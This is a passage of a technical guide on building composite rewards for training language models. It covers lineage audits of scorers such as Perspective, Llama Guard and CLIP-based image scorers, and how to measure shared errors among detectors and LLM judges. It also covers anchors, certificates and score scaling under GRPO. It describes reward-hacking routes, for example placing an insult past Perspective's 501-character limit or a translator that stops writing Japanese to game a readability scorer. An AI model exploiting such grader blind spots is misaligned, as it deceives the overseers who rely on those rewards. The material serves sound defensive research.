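A more recent review by Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If a developer removes everything Perspective flags and then grades the trained model with Perspective, the model gets credit for reproducing Perspective's mistakes. A held-out scorer that differs from every detector in the reward may still fail this way if it shares a source of labels with one of them, so it belongs in the audit too.

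Some exploitable flaws do not appear in any of the five columns. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that its published documentation omits. A policy that writes longer summaries could put an insult at character 600 without affecting its reward, unless the developer splits the text before scoring.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers, so a row in the table could go out of date unnoticed. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets so researchers can keep studying it. Anyone who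 trains a replacement on those scores should list Perspective as its teacher.

### Safety guard models

Guard models share a design, and some also share ancestors. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) credits Llama Guard with a template that Aegis, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian all adopted, in which a large language model is fine-tuned to write out its verdict. A shared template is a weak link, but Aegis Guard has a much stronger link to Llama Guard because NVIDIA made it by fine-tuning Llama Guard itself.

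On that evidence one might expect the two to behave alike, but they don't. Wen and colleagues compared guard models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that get flagged). The comparison includes Aegis Guard's stricter version, called Defensive:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard, F1 | Aegis Guard Defensive, F1 |
|---|---|---|
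| BeaverTails | 30.1 | 66.4 |
| ToxicChat | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 47.9 | 59.1 |

Fine-tuning changed the results greatly on two benchmarks and hardly at all on a third. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on a benchmark built from official safety policies. In finance, Llama Guard caught 13.5% of unsafe items and Aegis Guard Defensive 60.9%.

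Different miss rates do not make the misses independent. Llama Guard misses 86.5% of the unsafe finance items and Aegis Guard misses 39.1%, so the share that both miss must lie between 25.6% and 39.1%. At the upper end, Llama Guard catches nothing that Aegis Guard misses. If the misses were independent, both models would miss 33.8% of the items, only about five points below Aegis Guard's own miss rate. Llama Guard would be a poor addition here regardless of its ancestry, because it catches so little.

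The direction of the errors matters too. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models and concluded that they often produce more false negatives than false positives. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so an F1 above the recall means precision is higher still. In finance, F1 is above recall for 14 of the 19 models, and three others caught almost nothing. One exception is WildGuard on social-media messages, where its recall was 85% and its precision about 69%.

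In a reward, a tendency towards false negatives is more dangerous than one towards false positives, because each false negative is a bad output that scores well. The guard's tendency towards false negatives may partly reflect where its developers set the threshold between safe and unsafe. A reward that uses the guard's probability doesn't depend on that threshold, but it still gives high scores to any unsafe outputs that the guard ranks among the safest.

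An audit that recorded only base models would also miss shared training data. Na trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that reads a text in one pass, on 127,465 examples. The training set came from GuardReasoner, a family of larger models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. LeanGuard and the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner differ in size, architecture, base model and method, but they share training examples and have nearly the same average F1 (82.9 and 82.1). Similar averages do not prove that the two models miss the same prompts, but pairing them for diversity would be an easily avoidable risk.

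### Image scorers

Several popular image scorers depend on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Hong and colleagues describe HPSv2 and PickScore as versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. Aesthetic Score is a small network that takes CLIP's features (its numerical description of an image) as input. ImageReward uses a different image-and-text model, BLIP.

Aesthetic Score depends on CLIP most strictly, since two images with the same CLIP features must get the same score, however different they look to a person. HPSv2 and PickScore are less constrained because fine-tuning can adjust CLIP itself. One system, AR-GRPO, had this kind of overlap in its reward, which combined HPSv2.1 and CLIP with an image-quality model and a prompted vision-language model.

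Shared origins only partly predict how these scorers behave. When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator on HPS alone, its Aesthetic Score rose too, but its PickScore showed no consistent upward trend, even though PickScore is nominally more closely related to HPS. Scorers not built on CLIP also often failed to penalise visibly distorted images, so excluding CLIP-based scorers from the panel would not have removed that blind spot.

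### Preference reward models

A preference reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score replies, usually on pairs of replies in which someone has marked the better one. Developers have few popular base models and preference datasets to choose from, so overlaps are common. Two reward models from different companies may share a base model, and two with different base models may share preference data.

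To see what reward models inherit from their base models, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading open reward models score single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models were based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those based on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five about relationships and none about achievement, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

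Preference data does not explain this difference. One developer had trained reward models on both bases with the same data, and the Gemma-based model still scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs under identical conditions and found the same difference, which persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data.

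They traced it to the base models with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward that would turn one model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt. Words that neither model would ever produce can have huge log ratios, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the implied reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model had "Freedom" at the top. "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes. A developer could run the same comparison on two candidate base models before training or downloading any reward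 model.

These are differences in preference, and favoring "Freedom" is not an error in the way that passing a false claim is. They matter to a composite because reward models with the same base would all push the policy in the same direction. Earlier work that Christian and colleagues cite attributed 27% of the variance in token-rank differences between reward models to the choice of base. That is a large share for one column of the audit, though most of the variance has other causes.

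### How well lineage predicts shared errors

In the largest test of lineage, Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) collected the answers of 349 language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM. Random guessing among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%.

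Kim and colleagues then used regression to predict the agreement rate for each pair. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where many models are proprietary and the regression doesn't include architecture, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where predicted agreement was 13.5 points higher for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 5 points higher on the Hugging Face data. Lineage thus predicted more on the Hugging Face data, where more of it was recorded, but even there the baseline for unrelated models was about 40%, three times the chance rate.

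These agreement rates do not carry over directly to pass/fail detectors, which always agree when both are wrong. In a third experiment, which is closer to a composite reward, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's error. Their regression predicts a correlation of 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. For two models from the same company, the predicted correlation was 0.02 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 0.65 probably overstates how much error the models themselves share, because subtracting an inaccurate human rating adds the same mistake to every model's error.

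Accuracy can distort comparisons of models in another way, because two good models agree on most items simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which removes this effect:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two guard models with 90% accuracy would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of items by chance. If they agree on 94%, then $k = 0.12/0.18 = 0.67$. When the accuracies are equal, as here, $k$ equals the error correlation. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to use the models' probabilities and to treat different wrong answers as disagreement.

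Goel and colleagues used their similarity measure to test whether language models favour similar models when they act as judges. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for the accuracy of the model being judged, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. This is why the policy has its own row. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so replacing every detector with a stronger one could make the detectors' mistakes more alike.

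Two 2026 studies of judge panels report error correlations directly. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) formed 21 judges by giving seven models from different providers three prompts each, and had them check product descriptions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two replies.

| Study | Pair of judges | Mean error correlation |
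|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | Same model, different prompts | 0.53 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Models from different families | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Same model, different training seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Different Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| Hossain and colleagues | A frontier model and a small open model | 0.07 |

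Scarinci and colleagues label the 0.53 "within-family", but each of their families is one model, so the figure doesn't cover different models from one company. It does show that rewording a prompt adds little diversity. By the formula for the effective number of detectors, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, while seven judges with one prompt each would have been equivalent to 2.3. The true correlations may be higher than the measured ones. The researchers accepted the existing label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, so they didn't count errors that the majority shared with the label.

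Hossain and colleagues found less support for lineage as a guide to shared errors. Their main panel had five small open models with two prompt styles each. On one dataset, judges from the same family had an error correlation 0.19 higher than judges from different families, but on another it was 0.08 lower. Sharing a prompt style made no difference on that second dataset. Among frontier judges, combining models from different companies brought no benefit, and the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok models had an error correlation of 0.56, making it equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

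Wrong reference labels could account for much of that last figure. The three judges were about 92% accurate. Suppose that 4% of the reference labels are wrong, that all three judges answer those items correctly, and that their real errors are independent. Each judge would then seem to err on 8% of items, half of which would be the mislabeled items shared by all three, and the measured correlation would be 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had little effect, but they tested this on the open models, which make far more errors of their own. They also adjusted for the difficulty of the items, as measured by the open models' errors, and the frontier correlation barely changed.

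Low correlation alone does not make a good panel either. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same data, the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, below the highly correlated trio's 93.3%. On a safety dataset, where the frontier models were only slightly more accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. A lineage audit records neither the correlations nor the detectors' individual error variances.

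### What an audit can rule out

An audit is most useful for rejecting panels. If two candidates are the same model with different prompts or training seeds, or if they learned from the same labels, a developer has good reason to count them as little more than one detector. The developer can also use an audit to rule out a held-out scorer that shares a teacher or training set with the reward. This check matters more because the developer relies on that scorer to detect any other problems.

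Detectors' errors may not be independent even if the table shows no overlaps. Kim and colleagues found two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Incomplete documentation hides other links. Jigsaw, for example, never fully described Perspective's annotators and data sources. An overlap can also lead someone to overestimate how similar two detectors are. Anyone who assumed that Aegis Guard behaves like Llama Guard would have rejected a much better detector.

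The developers of the document summariser might use an audit to choose their second entailment detector. Suppose the first is a prompted language model, and the second could be either the same model with a reworded prompt or a downloaded model from another family. If the correlations from Scarinci and colleagues' panel applied, the effective number of detectors would be 1.31 with the reworded prompt and 1.49 with the unrelated model. The unrelated model is the better choice, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap between 1.31 and the 2 that independent detectors would give.

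## Measuring shared errors before training

A lineage table can suggest that two detectors fail together, but measuring how often they do requires outputs of known quality. The developers of the document summariser can't afford enough labels for training, but they need only several hundred to a few thousand for this measurement.

### Building the error matrix

Suppose the developers are considering three entailment detectors, A, B and C. They can measure the detectors' errors in four steps:

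1. For each prompt, draw 64 outputs from the starting policy. Keep four at random, plus the outputs that the planned reward ranks highest among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Afrin and Shihab also nest their batches like this, so that a difference between K = 4 and K = 64 doesn't come from a fresh set of draws.
2. Have people check each kept summary against its document without seeing the detectors' scores. Their verdicts are the anchor.
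3. Make a table with a row for each output and a column for each detector. Enter 1 where the detector's verdict differs from the anchor's, and 0 elsewhere.
4. Separate the rows for bad outputs from the rows for good ones. A 1 in a bad row is a miss, and a 1 in a good row is a false alarm.

A detector that outputs a probability needs a pass mark before step 3. For a complementary composite, the labellers should give one verdict per property and one overall. A flaw that no detector covers, such as the missing bridge closure, would appear only in the overall verdict.

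Skipping step 4 can distort the correlation in either direction. Suppose 300 of 1,000 summaries are bad, and A and B miss 20% and 15% of them with a correlation of 0.42. If each also wrongly flags 10% of the good summaries, independently of the other, the correlation over all 1,000 rows falls to 0.18. If instead two detectors never flag a good summary and each independently misses 40% of the bad ones, their correlation over all rows is 0.32, because all their errors fall on bad summaries.

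### Correlations and joint misses

For two columns of zeros and ones, the error correlation is called the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two detectors' miss rates and $p_{AB}$ is the share of bad outputs that both miss. Suppose that A misses 60 of the 300 bad summaries, B misses 45 and C misses 30, with these overlaps:

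| Detectors | Bad summaries they all miss | Expected if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 27 | 9 | 0.42 |
| A and C | 18 | 6 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 15 | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 0.9 | |

The mean phi is 0.36, so the three detectors are equivalent to 1.74 independent ones. Phi cannot reach 1 when the miss rates differ. Even if A missed every summary that C misses, their phi would be only 0.67, so a phi of 0.33 is half the maximum.

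All three detectors miss 12 of the bad summaries, or 4%. The developers have to count these directly, because the figures for single detectors and pairs are consistent with anywhere from 3 to 15 joint misses.

Using phi as the correlation in a standard statistical model can badly underestimate the joint failure rate. Such models typically assume that each 0 or 1 comes from an underlying normal variable, and the correlation between those variables is higher than phi. Chen's 67 models had a mean phi of 0.53 on competition maths problems, which corresponds to an underlying correlation of 0.78. With 0.78, the predicted joint failure rate is 2.1%, already below the observed 5.2%. With 0.53, the prediction falls to 0.16%.

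The winners at K = 4, 16 and 64 show how selection changes the errors. Phi alone is a poor guide, because selection can lower the correlation while making the errors worse. Winners tend to have a high average error across the detectors, so that average varies less among winners than among all outputs, while the differences between detectors vary as much as before. If two detectors have normal errors with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and true quality is also normal with variance 1, the correlation falls to about 0.47 among best-of-16 winners, but the average error rises from 0 to 1.05. The developers should therefore also record how many winners are bad and how much the detectors overrate them.

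### How many bad outputs to label

Even if no bad output in the sample gets past every detector, the true joint miss rate could still be above zero. A rate of $p$ produces no joint miss among $n$ bad outputs with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). With no joint miss in 300 bad outputs, the rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 bad candidates gets past every detector. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 bad outputs with no joint miss, which means labelling about 30,000 outputs if 10% of the policy's outputs are bad.

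Small counts above zero are imprecise too. The 12 joint misses in 300 are compatible with a rate from about 2% to 7%. When Chen had 18 models attempt 63 hard programming problems, all 18 failed on five, a rate of 7.9% with an interval from 2.6% to 17.6%. These calculations treat the outputs as independent, but summaries of the same document often share a flaw. The developers would therefore learn less from 300 bad summaries of 75 documents than from 300 bad summaries of 300 documents.

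Joint misses can occur only among outputs that every detector passes, so the developers can label fewer outputs by concentrating on those. If 500 summaries pass all three detectors and people find 10 of them bad, 2% of the panel's approvals are wrong. The developers would still need to label a random sample of the other outputs to estimate miss rates and phi.

Estimating the effective number takes fewer labels than estimating the joint miss rate. In Kohli's study of nine judges, the estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 items. But those judges were wrong on about a third of the items, and measuring rarer errors would take a larger sample.

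### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's panel contained nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, MNLI, the models judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what an entailment detector does. SNLI uses the same task, while AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, spread evenly across low, medium and high levels of human disagreement. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the anchor.

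On MNLI, the phi coefficients of the 36 pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. The effective number of 2.18 has a confidence interval from 2.07 to 2.31. A second method, which does not assume that all pairs are equally correlated, gave 2.16. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items and right on 290.

Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another at three levels of difficulty. He then simulated 10,000 sets of votes for every item to see how accurate the majority would have been if the judges were independent. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority. Judges may fail together because some items are hard for all of them, but the three difficulty levels explained only 6.8% of this gap, and ten levels explained 13.5%.

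The panel did little better than its best member on MNLI and worse on the other datasets, which included a test of choosing the better of two replies, RewardBench:

| Dataset | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
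| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced it to 1.93. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. The last two results fit the earlier finding that lineage only partly predicts shared errors.

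Some of the shared errors may come from the labels. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that people disagreed on most, and on 22 of them the most common label had less than half the votes. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was 2.67, which corresponds to a mean phi of about 0.30.

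The study tested the panel only on items fixed in advance, with no policy searching for ones that would fool it. A policy trained on the panel's votes would be rewarded for producing more outputs like the 51. The study does not show whether the effective number would stay near 2.18 as that happened.

### Different designs, same mistakes

Combining a classifier that outputs only probabilities with language models that reason before they answer may add less independence than a developer expects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifier-like models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges on 5,003 human-labelled verdicts. On the errors Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's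 most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a shared tendency to grade lower could explain why, on graded scales, the models agreed more with one another than with people. On essays by language learners, Jev and the three language models matched the human grade only 13% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. The raters had instructions that the models lacked. But the Decider, using the same texts as the other models, reached 47%, so the missing instructions can't fully explain the gap.

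Models in medical ensembles also make the same mistakes. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ensembles of three models each on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. It counted a synchronized failure when all three models in an ensemble chose the same wrong option. The rate averaged 5.9% when the models had only the question and 6.5% when they also received retrieved reference material.

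In the ensemble of large frontier models, retrieval raised accuracy from 85.5% to 87.0% but also raised synchronized failures from 7.0% to 9.0%, so 18 of the ensemble's 26 remaining wrong answers were unanimous. All three models received the same retrieved passages, which may have led them to the same mistakes. These models answer questions and don't score outputs, but detectors that all read the same truncated document would run a similar risk.

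The failures were concentrated in a few questions. Wind and colleagues tested 34 models on 200 questions, and without reference material, more than half of the models chose an option that could plausibly harm a patient on each of the same 15 questions. Because failures can cluster like this, joint misses are worth reading one by one. The 12 summaries that fooled all three entailment detectors might contain only one or two kinds of flaw, such as a date attached to the wrong event.

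### Why agreement cannot replace an anchor

Since labels cost money, developers may be tempted to treat agreement among the detectors as evidence that they are right. But a shared error leaves agreement intact, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no other statistic of the scores can reveal it either without further assumptions. Take any function $h$ of the output that averages zero, add it to true quality and subtract it from every detector's error:

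$$s_j = (q + h) + b_j + (\varepsilon_j - h)$$

The scores stay the same, so every statistic computed from them does too. But the shared error has changed by $h$, which can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose the policy produces two summaries of the bridge report equally often. One copies the sentence about the inspectors' visit, and the other mentions the closure. Both entailment detectors score the copied sentence 0.8 and the other summary 0.6. These scores may be exactly right. But the true values could also be 0.5 and 0.9, in which case both detectors overrate the copied sentence by 0.3 and underrate the other summary by 0.3. Because the scores are identical in both cases, best-of-K picks the copied sentence either way, even though it is the worse summary in the second case.

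### When the anchor is wrong

An automatic score needs more than a name that suggests quality to serve as an anchor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored free-text legal answers with standard automatic measures of relevancy and correctness. The two measures had a rank correlation of −0.46, so a detector that rewarded correct answers would look faulty against the relevancy score. The researchers also checked their ranking of the models against a separate language-model judge and blind scoring by legal experts, and both agreed closely with it.

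Even an anchor that is right on average can make detectors appear to share errors. If its label is $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$, the measured error of detector $j$ is $\varepsilon_j - \eta$. The same $\eta$ enters every column of the error matrix, so it adds $\tau^2$ to every entry of the covariance matrix without changing how much the detectors disagree with one another. Suppose four detectors have independent errors with variance 1, and the anchor noise has variance 0.5. Each pair would have a measured correlation of $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$, and the panel would seem to be worth two independent detectors instead of four.

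Two anchors can remove this false shared error. The developer computes every detector's errors against the first anchor, computes them again against the second, and takes the covariance between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_j - \eta_1,\; \varepsilon_k - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_j, \varepsilon_k)$$

This holds if the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the detectors' errors. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the panel's average error had a true variance of 0.625. With one anchor, the estimate rose to 1.626 when the anchor noise had variance 1. With two anchors, the estimate stayed at about 0.62 at every noise level.

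Finding two such anchors is harder than doing the algebra. Afrin and Shihab compared held-out reward models from the Llama and Mistral families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts. If two anchors share a mistake, the method leaves it in the estimate. Pairing an exact checker with a learned judge is more credible, but few properties of a summary can be checked exactly.

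With pass/fail labels, a second person can quickly recheck every joint miss. That person should also recheck a sample of the outputs that all the detectors passed and the first labeller called good, because rechecking only the joint misses could lower their number but never raise it.

### An estimate is cheaper than a guarantee

Afrin and Shihab also turn the two-anchor method into a certificate, an upper limit on $v$, the variance of the panel's combined error, that holds with a stated probability. For each of $m$ prompts, they draw two outputs and subtract the anchor's label from the panel's score for each. The difference between the two results removes any offset that is constant for the prompt. They compute this difference with each anchor, multiply the two differences together and halve the product. The average over all prompts is the estimate $\hat v$, to which they add a safety margin:

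$$v_{\max} = \hat v + C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are the largest possible sizes of the two differences. Both constants equal 2 when all scores lie between 0 and 1. The allowed probability of error, $\delta$, was 0.025.

The certificate was tested on grade-school maths problems, with exact answer matching and a held-out reward model as the two anchors. With 80 pairs, the margin was 0.61, while the median estimate was only 0.017. In all 855 combinations of panel, combination rule and K, the resulting limit on lost quality was the largest loss possible, so the certificate was correct but uninformative.

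The margin depends on the range of possible values and the number of pairs, so it doesn't shrink when the observed errors are small. Reducing it to 0.017 would take

$$m = \frac{4^2 \times \log 40}{2 \times 0.017^2} \approx 100{,}000$$

pairs. A developer with a few hundred labels can still report an estimate of $v$ with an ordinary confidence interval. That interval would describe the outputs in the sample, without the certificate's guarantee about the output that a search selects.

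### Comparing outputs to the same prompt

The usual check on a single detector is its correlation with human labels across a dataset, which can be misleading when the detector will choose among outputs for one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the top-graded answer captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve over a random pick. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

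Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Both tended to be low on the same prompts, but that does not help in choosing between four answers to the same prompt. Based on Landesberg's figures, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the correlation.

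Ties made selection even harder. The judge used only about 20 different grades and gave the same one to both answers in 67% of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which answer was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the test easier. A ready-made classifier that scores one output at a time can't make this comparison. It will rarely produce exact ties, but if it gives every summary of a document a probability near 0.99, small errors could determine which one ranks highest.

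Developers can check for this problem because the error-matrix procedure uses four random outputs per prompt. When they have graded labels, they can subtract each prompt's average from the scores and from the labels before computing correlations. This also keeps harmless offsets that are constant within a prompt from showing up as shared error in the pooled data.

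## Putting scores on one scale and setting the weights

How strongly each detector in a composite reward influences training depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary among the policy's answers to one prompt. Suppose a developer gives two detectors a weight of 0.5 each. Across several summaries of one document, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.05 for the first detector and 0.5 for the second. A difference of one standard deviation then changes the reward by 0.025 for the first detector and 0.25 for the second, so the second has ten times as much influence. If their scores are uncorrelated, the first accounts for only 1% of the reward's variance. Weights of 0.91 and 0.09 would give the two detectors equal influence.

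The spread across a whole dataset is a poor substitute for the spread within prompts, because it also includes differences between prompts. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5 as a judge, the spread within prompts was about half the overall spread.

### Choosing a common scale

Reward model scores often have no natural units. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, used two popular reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to score answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Two correct answers, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles), scored −1.3 and −19.3 on Skywork, and 0.084 and 0.032 on ArmoRM. The gap is about 350 times as large on Skywork's scale, so Skywork's score would almost entirely determine a plain sum of the two. *reward-lens* (2026) found a similar mismatch over hundreds of pairs of answers, with typical differences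 of 4 to 10 units for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

Rescaling can't correct an error that both models make. Both scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, higher than Farah (−18.8 and 0.035), so any sum with positive weights also ranks Sock above Farah.

Detectors that all output probabilities still need a choice of scale. Suppose the document summariser produces two summaries. The first has a civility score (one minus the toxicity probability) of 0.999 and an entailment score of 0.50. The second has 0.990 and 0.90. With equal weights, the winner depends on the scale:

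| Scale | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.999 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 0.990 + 0.90 = 1.89 | Summary 2 |
| Log odds | 6.91 + 0 = 6.91 | 4.60 + 2.20 = 6.79 | Summary 1 |
| z-score | 0.71 − 0.71 = 0 | −0.71 + 0.71 = 0 | Tie |
| Calibrated to human labels | 0.995 + 0.40 = 1.40 | 0.995 + 0.70 = 1.70 | Summary 2 |

With raw probabilities, the civility detector has very little effect on the reward because its scores are bunched close to 1. With log odds, a tiny difference in civility probability outweighs a large one in entailment probability. A z-score is a score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Using z-scores gives both detectors the same spread, whether or not the differences within each detector's scores are meaningful.

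Calibration replaces a score with the share of similarly scored, labelled outputs that people accepted. The last row assumes that people found 99.5% of summaries civil at either civility score, and judged 40% and 70% of summaries faithful at the two entailment scores. The gap between the civility scores disappears because people accepted the same share of summaries at both. Afrin and Shihab recommend calibration for detectors whose raw scores don't have equal intervals, and suggest using isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve to labelled outputs. They warn that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to make them safe to add.

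Calibration needs labels, and a curve fitted to the starting model's outputs may not hold for later ones. Calibration also doesn't remove shared errors. If two detectors both overrate copied sentences, the curve corrects each detector's average score but not its ranking of a copied sentence against an original one. In a complementary composite, the developers still have to decide how many unfaithful summaries are as bad as one toxic summary.

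### What GRPO does to a weighted sum

Many developers train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Let $R_i = \sum_j w_j s_{j,i}$ be the composite reward of output $i$. GRPO computes the output's advantage, the number that determines how far training raises or lowers its probability, as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group of outputs for the same prompt. Because the division comes after the sum, it leaves a pull of 1 to 10 as it was. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that, in a large group with uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. In the opening example, these correlations are 0.10 and 0.995.

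Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment shows the effect with two ready-made scorers. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, rewarding the sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, a measure of how easy Japanese text is to read. The readability scores varied more than the BLEURT scores. A Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't part of the reward, preferred this model's translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, it preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time. The readability measure had the same blind spot in both runs, but in the first run the loss of accuracy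 lowered the summed reward too little to offset the gain in readability score.

GRPO's division also discards information about how much better one output is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates this with two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards. If the outputs' total rewards are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better output now satisfies both criteria instead of one.

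With continuous scores, the total doesn't show which detectors contributed to it, and *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives outputs with the same total the same advantage. This is not a defect if the weights express the trade-off the developer wants, because two outputs with the same total are then equally good by definition. If the weights are rough guesses, however, the policy can trade accuracy for readability at a rate the developer would not have accepted.

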